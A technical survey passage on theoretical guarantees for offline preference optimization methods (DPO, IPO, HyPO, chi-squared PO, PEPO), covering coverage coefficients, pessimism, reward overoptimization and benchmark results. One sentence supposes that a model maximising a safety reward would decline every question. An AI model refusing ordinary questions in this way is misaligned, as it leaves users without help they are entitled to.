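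The proof allows DPO to learn the rewards of A and B almost perfectly. Its implicit reward has mean-square error ε on responses from the reference, and the proof even grants it the right constant for the prompt. Now consider the policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by √ε. Both probabilities are then smaller than those of the best policy by the factor e^(−√ε/β), and the missing weight, 1 − e^(−√ε/β), has to go to C. With √ε = 0.1 this is 9.5% for β = 1, and 86% for β = 0.05. Since the reference never gives C, the KL divergence is infinite and J_β(π) = −∞. (The printed proof divides by the normalising constant where it should multiply, which doesn't affect the argument.)

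The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. True rewards are bounded, and under the generous assumption about the constant, the weight on C shrinks to zero as ε does. But the constant cannot be determined from real comparisons, and without it the result can be worse. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B), so a policy that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90% of the time has the same loss as the best policy, with any amount of data, even if C is the worst response.

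IPO fails for the same reason. Its loss fixes the ratio of A to B and leaves their total free. (Song and colleagues give the log ratio as p/β instead of (2p − 1)/(2β), but any finite value would do.)

Under the proposition, a bad policy with a small loss exists, but training may not find it. If each response has its own adjustable score, the DPO loss has zero gradient for C's score, so training that starts at the reference leaves C at probability zero. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so a change that separates A from B also moves C, and training could find the bad policy. Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated responses, half of them covered by the data, and found that DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half. Plain gradient descent from a uniform start couldn't have done that, because it keeps the sum of the covered scores fixed, and spreading those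 scores apart increases the covered responses' total probability. The rise must have come from the optimiser, the starting point or the way the policy was parametrised.

A second construction in the same paper does not require a response with zero reference probability. The reference gives one response with probability 1/m⁴, and the implicit reward overrates it by m, so the mean-square error is only 1/m². With m = 10, β = 1 and all true rewards equal, the reference gives that response 0.01% of the time and the error is 0.01, but the resulting policy gives it 69% of the time.

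### The two guarantees

Theorem 4.1 (2024) states that global coverage is enough for DPO:

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ constant · C_glo · √ε,

where ε is again the mean-square error of the implicit reward under the reference. The proof uses the same split of suboptimality as before. The KL penalties are the same under true and estimated rewards, so they cancel, and the DPO policy is by construction optimal for its implicit reward. What remains is the error in the reward gap between a response from π* and a response from π̂. Moving each of the two responses to the reference distribution costs a factor C_glo in the mean square, so C_glo² in total, and the square root leaves C_glo.

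This bound is looser than necessary. Bounding the errors at π* and π̂ separately, with the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the first section, gives 2√(C_glo·ε). For 100-token texts, that reduces the factor from 10^470 to about 10^235, which is still too large to be useful.

For the two-stage method, Song and colleagues assume that every reward model in the class has outputs between −R′ and R′. The trained policy can then gain at most 2R′ in estimated reward over the reference. It would not pay a larger penalty than it gains, so

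KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the value of β in their experiments, 2R′/β is 40. Theorem 4.2 (2024) then bounds the suboptimality by a constant times C_KL·√ε, where C_KL is taken at radius 2R′/β and ε is now the error of the reward model. The proof is the same as for Theorem 4.1, except that the two policies are known to lie in the ball. For π*, this also requires the true rewards to be within R′.

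C_KL can be too large to express this guarantee well, but the closed form of the two-stage policy gives a better bound. The policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β)/Z, so no density ratio can exceed e^(2R′/β), however many responses are possible. With R′ = 1, this bound is 7.4 at β = 1, which makes the guarantee useful, but 2.4 × 10^17 at β = 0.05.

### Does the advantage come from sampling or from the bounded reward?

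Suppose DPO and the two-stage method choose from the same set of reward functions R, so that DPO's candidate policies are exactly the optima for the rewards in R. DPO then maximises the same likelihood over the same functions as the first stage of the two-stage method. If the second stage finds its optimum, both methods return the same policy. Sampling only computes the policy that the closed form already determines, so it cannot give a statistical advantage by itself.

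Two results in the paper are consistent with this. Song and colleagues (2024) note that their counterexample also defeats the two-stage method if the learned reward of the uncovered response can grow without limit. They dismiss this case as unrealistic because developers clip or normalise rewards. Theorem D.1 shows that DPO has the same guarantee as the two-stage method, with the same C_KL, if its policy is constrained to satisfy KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. The theorem does not require a bound on the implicit reward.

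So the separation comes from a limit on how far the policy can move. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the theorem as a contrast between offline methods, which need global coverage, and online methods such as PPO, which need only partial coverage. It omits the condition that the reward is bounded, and the contrast does not hold without that condition.

In practice the two methods differ because one limit is much easier to impose than the other. Clipping the output of a reward model takes one line of code. DPO's implicit reward is β times a log ratio summed over every token, and the loss does not limit it on texts outside the data. Limiting the KL divergence requires sampling from the policy to see which texts it now prefers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* makes the related point that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss determines preference probabilities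 only for pairs that the data contain.

Bounding the reward also gives little protection when β is small. In the example with the overrated rare response, clipping r̂ to between −1 and 1 limits the overestimate to 2. With β = 1, the policy then gives that response less than 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.05, the overestimate multiplies the response's weight by e^40, and the policy gives almost nothing else. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL-penalised two-stage method cannot achieve a guarantee under single-policy coverage, since the density ratio can be enormous even when the KL divergence is modest.

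Coverage can come from shared features as well as density ratios, and this helps DPO as it does reward models. Suppose A, B and C have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the true weights are 1 and 10, so their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compare only A with B. The features of C differ from those of B exactly as those of B differ from those of A, so the A–B comparisons are enough to identify C as the best response. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, DPO raises the probability of C from 33% to 99% and lowers the probabilities of A and B, the two responses it was trained on. (The preprint prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make C the worst.) Song and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general.

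The example is relevant to a pattern that puzzled developers, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing responses. This is harmless if the probability moves to better texts that the features identify correctly. If nothing links the uncovered texts to the covered ones, the pattern can be the failure described in the proposition.

### HyPO: a KL penalty on the policy's own samples

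The KL-constrained version of DPO suggests a practical method, which Song and colleagues call HyPO. At each step the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate KL(π‖π_ref), which it subtracts with a weight λ. It needs no reward model and no new labels. (A method with nearly the same name, in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024), does collect new labels during training.)

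The main experiment, from 2024, used small Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts with human judgments of summaries. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments of 600 examples. The last column follows from the measured KL divergence, as explained below.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference | C^π is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
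| 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 | 9 × 10^29 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 | 2 × 10^21 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The fall in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs, but the penalty is designed to produce it. The smaller model's gain in win rate, about four points, is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method. The larger model's gain is clear. HyPO still did worse than PPO in earlier experiments with the same set-up, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory does not explain all the strengths of the two-stage method. A separate reward model may generalise better.

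They also fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of chat comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the original model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. HyPO had an extra penalty on length in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not account for all of its gains. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

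### What a measured KL divergence says about coverage

The KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio over the policy's responses, and C^π is the average of the ratio itself. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

C^π = E_π[π/π_ref] ≥ e^(KL(π‖π_ref)).

For the 1.4B model trained with DPO, e^44.9 is about 3 × 10^19. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policy has moved from the reference by an average of at least 0.85 per token. It makes a typical token of its own summaries about 2.3 times as probable as the reference does. The change per token is modest, but the ratios multiply across the summary.

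By the bound in the first section, the error in a policy's estimated gain is at most of order √(C^π·log|R|/n). The dataset has 92,900 training pairs. Even with log|R| and the constants set to one, the bound for the DPO policy is about 18 million units of reward, while rewards span a range of perhaps ten. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 3 × 10^21 comparisons. The bound for HyPO is about 2,500, which is still far larger than the range of rewards.

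With 92,900 pairs, the bound meets a target of 0.1 only if C^π is at most 929. By Jensen's inequality, this requires a KL divergence below 6.8, or 0.13 per token. All four policies in the table are well above this limit. A policy below it could still have too large a C^π, because C^π can be far larger than e^KL.

Density ratios cannot explain why the four policies work, but this does not show that the policies are bad, and the best of them won half its comparisons. Any explanation has to use structure in the rewards, such as shared features, which can reduce the coefficient by many orders of magnitude, as it did in the 20-step example for FREEHAND. Pessimism would not make the density-ratio bound useful either if the comparator is itself this far from the reference. The calculation also assumes that the compared summaries came from π_ref, but they came from an existing OpenAI dataset, so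 the true coverage could be better or worse.

### A guarantee that depends on the loss function

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse DPO, IPO and similar methods in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, and their guarantee requires coverage of a single policy. This seems to contradict the result of Song and colleagues.

Their framework covers any method that minimises the average of ℓ(z) over the pairs, where

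z = log(π(a⁺|x)/ν(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/ν(a⁻|x)).

The base policy ν is π_ref in DPO and IPO, while some other methods use a uniform ν, which is equivalent to omitting it. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βz)), and IPO uses the squared loss (βz − 1)², with β scaled differently from before. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) had already sorted these methods by loss function and added SLiC, which uses the hinge loss.

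The guarantee is stated in terms of distance from a target policy. For every pair of responses, the target's value of z minimises the expected loss, given how often people prefer each response. For DPO under the BTL model, the target is the closed-form optimum, proportional to π_ref·exp(r*/β). When π_ref is uniform, it drops out and the target is proportional to exp(r*/β).

Theorem 3.6 (2025) bounds the average of KL(target‖π̂) by

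√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·Cε/c.

Here ε is how far the loss of π̂ exceeds that of the target, and c is the curvature of the loss, which converts a small excess loss into a small error in z. The coverage constant C compares the mean-square error of the learned log-probabilities on the target's responses with that on the data. It is at most the largest density ratio of the target to the data, and with linear features it can be much smaller. (The two square-root terms are unnecessary. They bound average errors that cancel exactly when one writes out the KL divergence, so the last term is enough.)

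The bound still depends on the other policies through e^R. The theorem assumes that the log-probability of every response, under every candidate policy, lies between −R/4 and R/4. No response can then have a probability below e^(−R/4), so there can be at most e^(R/4) responses. If the data come from the base policy, the assumption is a form of global coverage, with C_glo at most e^(R/4). It also rules out the counterexample with response C, whose log-probability under the reference is minus infinity. Since e^R is at least the fourth power of the number of responses, it is at least (10^470)^4 = 10^1880 for 100-token texts. Both papers therefore imply that a general guarantee for DPO must account for every possible response, one through the coverage coefficient and the other through the range of the log-probabilities.

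### Squared loss against logistic loss

The choice of loss matters because it determines the curvature c. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens exponentially as z grows, so once a pair has a large gap, a big change in the policy hardly affects the loss.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR for 20,000 steps with the logistic loss and with the squared loss, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with those of the starting model. Both losses improved the policy at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss versions stayed near their peak. With the squared loss, dividing by the reference probabilities was consistently better than leaving them out.

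At the end of training, the average gap z was 73.2 for the logistic loss with the reference as base policy and 4.7 for the squared loss. The reported curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0, respectively. Both omit a factor of β², and including it increases the ratio between them from about 3,000 to about 75,000. If these average gaps are used as R, the factor e^R is about 6 × 10^31 for the logistic loss and 108 for the squared loss.

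These measurements fit the theorem, but they do not isolate curvature as the cause. Each pair in such a dataset usually has one label, so a flexible model can keep lowering the logistic loss by widening every gap. The squared loss penalises any gap beyond its finite target, 1/β, which alone could prevent the collapse. The judge's instructions also favoured "very short" summaries, and the experiment covered one task and one model size.

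The squared loss has a drawback that the experiment doesn't measure. Its target for βz is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the first response wins. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0 under the BTL model. The targets are 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for the outer pair. A policy's values of βz must add up across pairs, so meeting the first two targets would make the outer value 0.92, and no policy can meet all three. The assumption that the target policy exists therefore fails here, although the logistic loss fits the same labels exactly. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theorem to targets that a policy meets only approximately, with an extra error term that does not shrink with more data. They concede that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than BTL.

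Their training runs also included a KL penalty towards the reference, with a coefficient of 0.005, and the logistic versions collapsed anyway.

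## Pessimism through a chi-squared penalty

The KL penalty did not stop the collapse in those training runs. KL divergence is a poor measure of how far to trust a reward model, because the model's error on a new policy depends on C^π, the average density ratio, which can be very large while the KL divergence stays modest. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise C^π itself. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO, 2024), changes one formula in the DPO loss, and its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy.

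### From reward error to penalty

Let ε be the root-mean-square error that the fitted reward makes about the gap between two responses to the same prompt, when both come from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument of the first section, in which the unknown constant for each prompt cancels, then gives

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε√C^π.

Since C^π is one plus the chi-squared divergence, a penalty on C^π is a chi-squared penalty.

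A learner could now maximise the lower bound V̂(π) − ε√C^π. The square root covers an average over all prompts, however, so the problem does not split into a separate one for each prompt. A penalty proportional to C^π does split, and it also gives a lower bound. For any β > 0,

ε√C^π ≤ (β/2)·C^π + ε²/(2β),

because the right side minus the left is half the square of √(βC^π) − ε/√β. Hence V̂(π) − (β/2)·C^π − ε²/(2β) is at most the true gain V(π), for every policy at once. The final term is the same for all policies, so the pessimistic choice π̂ is the policy that maximises V̂(π) − (β/2)·C^π. As in the first section, only the difference between the comparator's true gain and its lower bound remains, so the suboptimality is at most

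ε√C^π* + (β/2)·C^π* + ε²/(2β).

The middle term is the bias from penalising the comparator, and the last is the overestimation at π̂ that remains after the penalty. A larger β raises the bias and lowers the overestimation. At β = ε/√C^π*, these two terms each equal half of ε√C^π*, and the total, including the first term, is 2ε√C^π*.

Choosing that β requires knowing C^π*. For a comparator with coefficient 4, setting β = ε gives a bound of 4.5ε, compared with 4ε for the best β. For a comparator with coefficient 100, it gives 60.5ε, compared with 20ε. So without tuning, the bound grows with C^π* rather than its square root. Huang and colleagues prove that some value of β attains the sharper bound for all comparators at once, but they don't know how to find it from data.

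### What a KL penalty misses

Suppose the reference gives one response with probability 10^-6, and a policy moves half its probability to that response. The KL divergence is ½·log(0.5/10^-6) + ½·log(0.5), about 6.2 nats. The coefficient C^π is 0.5²/10^-6, or about 250,000.

Suppose the reward model overrates this response by 7 units. Only about two pairs in a million contain it, so the mistake adds 10^-4 to the mean-square error, and ε can be as low as 0.01. The policy's estimated gain is nevertheless 3.5 units too high. The error bound ε√C^π is 5 units, which covers this overestimate. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 subtracts 0.31 units, so the policy still looks excellent. If the response were a million times rarer, the KL penalty would only about double, but the same ε would allow an overestimate a thousand times larger, unless something capped the reward model's output.

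The chi-squared penalty errs in the other direction, by being too large. With β = 0.01 it subtracts 1,250 units from this policy's estimated reward, when subtracting 5 would cover the error bound. The penalty is linear in the coefficient and the error bound grows with its square root, so the two are close only for policies whose coefficient is near (ε/β)². The penalty rules out policies with much larger coefficients almost regardless of their estimated reward. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is weak against badly covered comparators.

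### The changed link function

DPO works because the optimum under a KL penalty reveals the reward: r*(x,a) equals β·log w plus a constant for the prompt, where w = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) is the density ratio. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this correspondence, because its optimum can give a poor response probability exactly zero, and a zero does not show how poor the response is. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty of the same weight β. If a penalty is β times the average of f(w) over reference responses, and its optimum keeps all probabilities positive, the reward equals β·f′(w) plus a constant. Here f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w·log w, so f′(w) is the link function

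φ(w) = w + log w.

χPO puts β·φ(w) into the BTL likelihood where DPO has β·log w. It maximises the average of

log σ(clip[β·φ(w⁺) − β·φ(w⁻)]),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the density ratios of the winning and losing responses, and clip limits the difference to between −2R_max and 2R_max.

The method is still pessimistic even though its loss contains no reward model. Every policy is the optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward β·φ(w), because that objective is concave and its gradient is zero at that policy. The trained policy therefore maximises its implicit reward minus the penalty, so the derivation above applies with the implicit reward as r̂.

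With the new link, φ(w) is close to w for large w, so the density ratio grows in proportion to reward divided by β instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no density ratio at the optimum exceeds 1 + R_max/β, whereas the KL penalty gives a bound of e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the two bounds are 21 and about 490 million.

Suppose the three responses from the first section, with reference probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, have fitted rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the third response almost always, while the χPO policy gives it about 18% of the time. If the third response really is better, χPO misses most of the gain, and the bias term reflects this loss. With β = 0.01, χPO gives the third response about 93% of the time.

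### A problem where KL-penalised methods learn too slowly

For each sample size n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which a KL-penalised method does not perform well for any value of β. The problem has two equally common prompts, each with a safe response of reference probability ½, two rare responses of probability 1/(2n) each, and a filler response with the remaining probability.

On the first prompt the safe response has reward ½, one rare response has reward 1, and the other two responses have reward 0. The learner's class contains only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response is the good one. With probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 6% at n = 2 and approaches 13.5%, the dataset contains neither rare response. The two functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. (The proof breaks the tie against the learner.)

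The comparator always gives the safe response, so its coefficient is only 2. But the KL-penalised policy multiplies the probability of the overrated rare response by e^(1/β) and that of the safe response by e^(1/(2β)). If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the rare response gets at least about half the probability, and the policy loses at least 1/16 on average over the two prompts, however large n is.

Raising β to 1/log n reduces the loss on the first prompt to about 1/√n. But a large β causes a loss on the second prompt, where the safe response is better than the others by only log 2/(2 log n), about 0.05 at n = 1,000. It keeps the policy too close to the reference to gain this small advantage. For every β above 1/(2 log n), the loss is at least log 2/(16 log n), a bound that halves only when n is squared.

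In a direct calculation at n = 1,000,000 with the wrong reward function chosen, the KL-penalized policy has a loss of about 0.006 at its best β, while the χPO policy with β = 0.001 has a loss of about 0.00006.

The first prompt also reproduces a pattern from the previous section, in which DPO lowers the probability of both winning and losing responses. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy gives the safe response 6% of the time, down from 50%, although that response is the best in the data. The χPO policy gives it 72% of the time.

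The example is limited because its class has two members, the tie is broken against the learner, and the problem changes with n. It rules out a general guarantee of order √(C^π*/n) for KL-penalised methods, but does not show that they do badly on a given dataset.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 3.1 (2024) assumes the BTL model, rewards between 0 and R_max, and pairs drawn independently from π_ref. It also assumes that the finite policy class Π contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. Finally, for any policy in the class and any two responses to a prompt, the implicit rewards β·φ(w) may differ by at most V_max. With K = V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(log(|Π|/δ)), the suboptimality against every comparator at once is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

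K·√(C^π*/n) + β·C^π* + K²/(βn).

These are the three terms of the derivation, with K/√n in place of ε. Tuning β to the comparator reduces them to K·√(C^π*/n). The appendix gives a constant of 68 for the tuned bound. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C^π* = 2 and the logarithm equal to 10, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 would take about two billion comparisons. The theorem is much more useful for understanding how the need for data scales with coverage than for deciding how many comparisons a developer should buy.

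The limit V_max is suspect because it implies that no policy in the class has a density ratio above roughly V_max/β, which is a form of all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues answer that the best policy under the mixed penalty satisfies such a limit anyway, so a learner can discard the policies that violate it and lose nothing. The same step fails for DPO because the best KL-penalised policy can have a ratio as large as e^(R_max/β). The theorem also does not follow from the limit alone. With β of order 1/√n, all density ratios are at most of order √n, and an all-policy bound would then shrink only as n^(−1/4).

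For a class built from reward models with outputs between 0 and R_max, V_max is at most 2R_max. A neural policy has no such guarantee. The small DPO model in the previous section had an average log density ratio of 44.9 on its own summaries, and β·φ(w) at that ratio is about 10^18 for β = 0.05. Clipping the loss keeps such values out of the error on the data pairs, but V_max reappears in the bound when the proof extends that error to another policy. A two-stage version avoids this factor by fitting a separate reward model with capped outputs, then training the policy with PPO under a smoothed penalty, with π_ref + ηπ in the denominator for a small η. Its bound has R_max in place of V_max and an extra term that shrinks with the number of unlabelled prompts, which are cheap to collect.

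The guarantee also depends on the BTL model. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of one policy is not enough when no reward function explains the preferences, as a later section describes.

### Summaries under long training and weak penalties

The experiments used the TL;DR summarisation data and a Pythia reference model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with reference summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

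| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the two methods are indistinguishable there. χPO is more robust to a poor choice of β or too much training. For the same β, it also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence.

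Two features of the set-up weaken the link with the theorem. The plain link function made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced the term w with w^α. They searched over α in {¼, 1} and over the weight of the logarithm, separately for different rows, but did no matching search for DPO. If the appendix's list of settings gives 1 + α, only the second row used α = 1, which is the chi-squared penalty, and the others used w^¼, which gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared. Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate for this intermediate penalty, but do not write out the proof.

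### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another way to introduce pessimism is to keep the logarithm in DPO and add a supervised loss that rewards the policy for giving high probability to good example responses. Its main proponents are Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Their example has one comparison, in which response a beats b, and a third response c that nobody judged. Every policy that never gives b minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives c half the time. Adding log π(a) to the objective makes the policy that always gives a the only optimal one.

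Their theory starts from a game. The learner picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function that minimises

(misfit to the labels) + α·(gain of the policy over a baseline, less a KL penalty).

This resembles the game that Zhan and colleagues suggested, without proof, as a practical form of FREEHAND. Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for general reward classes. The policy that does best in this game has suboptimality of order C²·√(N_R/n), where N_R measures the complexity of the reward class and C measures how well the data cover the comparator.

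The game is hard to play with language models, so the method reverses the order of moves, and the adversary commits to a reward function before the learner responds. The learner's best response has the familiar closed form. If the baseline is the reference policy, substituting that form turns the second term into αβ·KL(π_ref‖π), the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Apart from a constant, this is −αβ times the average of log π(a|x) over reference responses, which is a supervised loss. The combined objective is DPO plus that loss.

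The swapped divergence is a weak penalty. Moving half the probability to the one-in-a-million response adds a penalty of only log 2 (0.69 nats), and the penalty would be the same if the response were far rarer. The guarantee therefore has to come from the game, and it carries over only if both orders of play give the same result. Liu and colleagues prove that they do when the reward class is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Linear classes are convex, but the class of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally is not.

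Huang and colleagues use the same two-prompt problem to show that the condition matters. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two reward functions fit equally well and have the same supervised term. DPO with the supervised loss can then return the wrong policy for every α, with the same losses as before. If the class also included the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of ½, the adversary would commit to that average because it fits the data equally well and leaves the learner less to gain. The resulting policy would mostly give the safe response.

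A class of only two reward functions is an extreme example of a non-convex class. A large network can probably approximate averages of many of its own reward functions, so the result removes the guarantee for such networks but does not imply that the method fails on them. Liu and colleagues report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 after applying their method to the training recipes of two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

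### When the source of the data is unknown

Both methods measure distance from a policy that the developer must know. That policy must also match the data, or at least be well covered by the data, but often it does not match. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback contains responses from a pool of models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), which replaces the density ratio with disagreement among several models.

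PEPO splits the comparisons into L disjoint parts and trains one policy on each with a modified DPO loss. It then gives each response a probability proportional to

min over the L policies of π_ℓ(a|x) · exp(−b(x,a)/β),

where b(x,a) is an extra penalty for rarely compared responses. A response that one policy overrates because of a few lucky labels scores well only if the others agree, and they have seen different labels.

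The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. If each policy's implicit reward for a response is below the true reward with probability at least one quarter, all L implicit rewards are too high with probability at most 0.75^L. For the bound to hold for all |X| prompts and |A| responses at once, L must grow with log(|X||A|), and Barla and colleagues set it to 3.5·log(|X||A|/δ), rounded up.

PEPO's modified loss includes a tie as a third outcome. This is because a pessimistic estimate has to put both "a beats b" and "b beats a" at or below their true probabilities, which is impossible if the two must sum to one. The loss assigns a tie a high probability when a pair has few comparisons, and the penalty b(x,a) comes from these tie probabilities. Without the penalty, Barla and colleagues could prove only bounds in which the all-policy coefficient still appears in the smaller terms.

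Theorem 4.1 (2026) covers the tabular setting, with finitely many prompts and responses and a separate adjustable probability for each. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator and every β > 0,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (logarithmic factors and powers of R_max) · √(C^π*·e^(R_max)·|X|·|A|²·log(1/δ)/n).

J_β is the true value minus the KL penalty, as in the analysis of DPO. C^π* has the true data distribution in the denominator, although the algorithm never uses that distribution. The bound grows with √C^π*, and the algorithm needs no tuning to the comparator. But the number of comparisons required grows with |X|·|A|², which is 400 for one prompt with 20 possible responses and more than 10^900 for 100-token responses.

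### PEPO in experiments

Barla and colleagues isolate the effect of a mismatched reference policy in a test with three responses, where the second is the best and makes up 93% of the data. When the reference policy equals the data distribution, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO. When the reference gives the second response only 0.025% of the time, χPO treats that response as if its concentrability coefficient were 4,000, though it is actually 1.08, and settles on a worse one. PEPO still finds the best response with enough data.

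Barla and colleagues also trained four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with L between 2 and 4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts against those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's stayed higher throughout. They report that PEPO also beat χPO and DPO with a supervised loss, and that its best win rates included 76.1% and 87.2%. However, they tried several values of L for PEPO but only one setting for χPO, and every run used the same random seed. They expect the gap to narrow on data from the reference policy itself.

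The version tested also differs from the one analysed. Even for one prompt with 20 responses, the theorem requires an ensemble of 21 at δ = 0.05, yet in a simulation of that size an ensemble of 3 worked best. The experiments on language models treat b(x,a) as a constant, which cancels from the combined policy. Sampling is also slow. To take the minimum over whole responses, the sampler draws a text from one policy and accepts it with some probability. As the policies diverge, it rejects almost every text, and one evaluation took about 80 hours on a single GPU. Most experiments therefore take the minimum token by token, which cuts this to about 1.25 hours. That rule is even more pessimistic, but no one has bounded its estimation error.

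No DPO-like method yet has a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown. χPO has one for general classes when the responses came from the reference policy, and PEPO has one for unknown distributions in tabular problems. Barla and colleagues call combining these guarantees the most important question their work leaves open. PEPO's output is a rule for combining several networks, not a single set of weights, so developers cannot use it as the starting point for further training.

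## Objectives with a KL penalty and faster learning rates

Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its true reward alone, and a KL penalty is a poor safeguard for that objective. Other analyses include the penalty in the objective and score a policy by J_β(π), its average true reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), as Song and colleagues did for DPO. Suboptimality is then J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂), where π* maximises J_β rather than the true reward. With this objective, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

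*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the KL-penalised objective is closer to what developers want. The policy that maximises reward alone always gives the same response to a prompt, while a language model should produce varied text that stays faithful to its training. For example, a model that maximised a reward for safety would tend to decline every question.

### A comparator close to the reference policy

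The comparator has the closed form that DPO uses, π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r*(x,a)/β)/Z(x). It is the reference policy, tilted towards responses with high reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, exp(r*/β) is at most exp(R_max/β). The normaliser Z(x) is the average of exp(r*/β) over reference responses, so it is at least 1. Therefore

π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

At R_max/β = 10, the limit is about 22,000. The derivation works for any reward function with values between 0 and R_max, so the limit also holds for every policy a learner could get by tilting the reference towards an estimated reward.

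If the data come from the reference policy, the comparator's coefficient is therefore always finite, with a bound that does not depend on the number of possible responses. But the bound may be too large to be useful, as it was in the previous section at β = 0.05. It also does not apply to data from another policy, because it compares π* only with the reference.

The limit exists partly because the goal is modest. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and β = 0.1. If the reference gives the good response 1% of the time, the comparator gives it 99.6% of the time, a ratio of about 100. If the reference gives it once in a million times, the ratio is about 21,600, which is close to the limit. But the comparator then gives the good response only 2.2% of the time, so a learner that matched the comparator exactly would miss about 98% of the available reward.

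### Why the error enters as a square

Substituting the closed form into J_β gives an exact identity for any policy π:

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Near the comparator π*, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so small deviations lose very little. Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and β = 0.1. The first response is better by 0.01, but the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.01. Under plain reward, a greedy learner picks the second and loses 0.01. Under the penalised objective, the comparator gives the first response 52.5% of the time, while the learner gives it 47.5% of the time and loses 0.0005. Halving both the true and estimated gaps would halve the plain loss but cut the penalised loss to a quarter.

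For a general estimate r̂, let e = r̂ − r* be its error, and let π_t be the reference policy tilted by the reward r* + t·e. Then π_0 is the comparator and π_1 is the learner's policy. Integrating along the path from one to the other gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β)·∫₀¹ t·Var_t(e) dt ≤ (1/(2β))·max_t Var_t(e),

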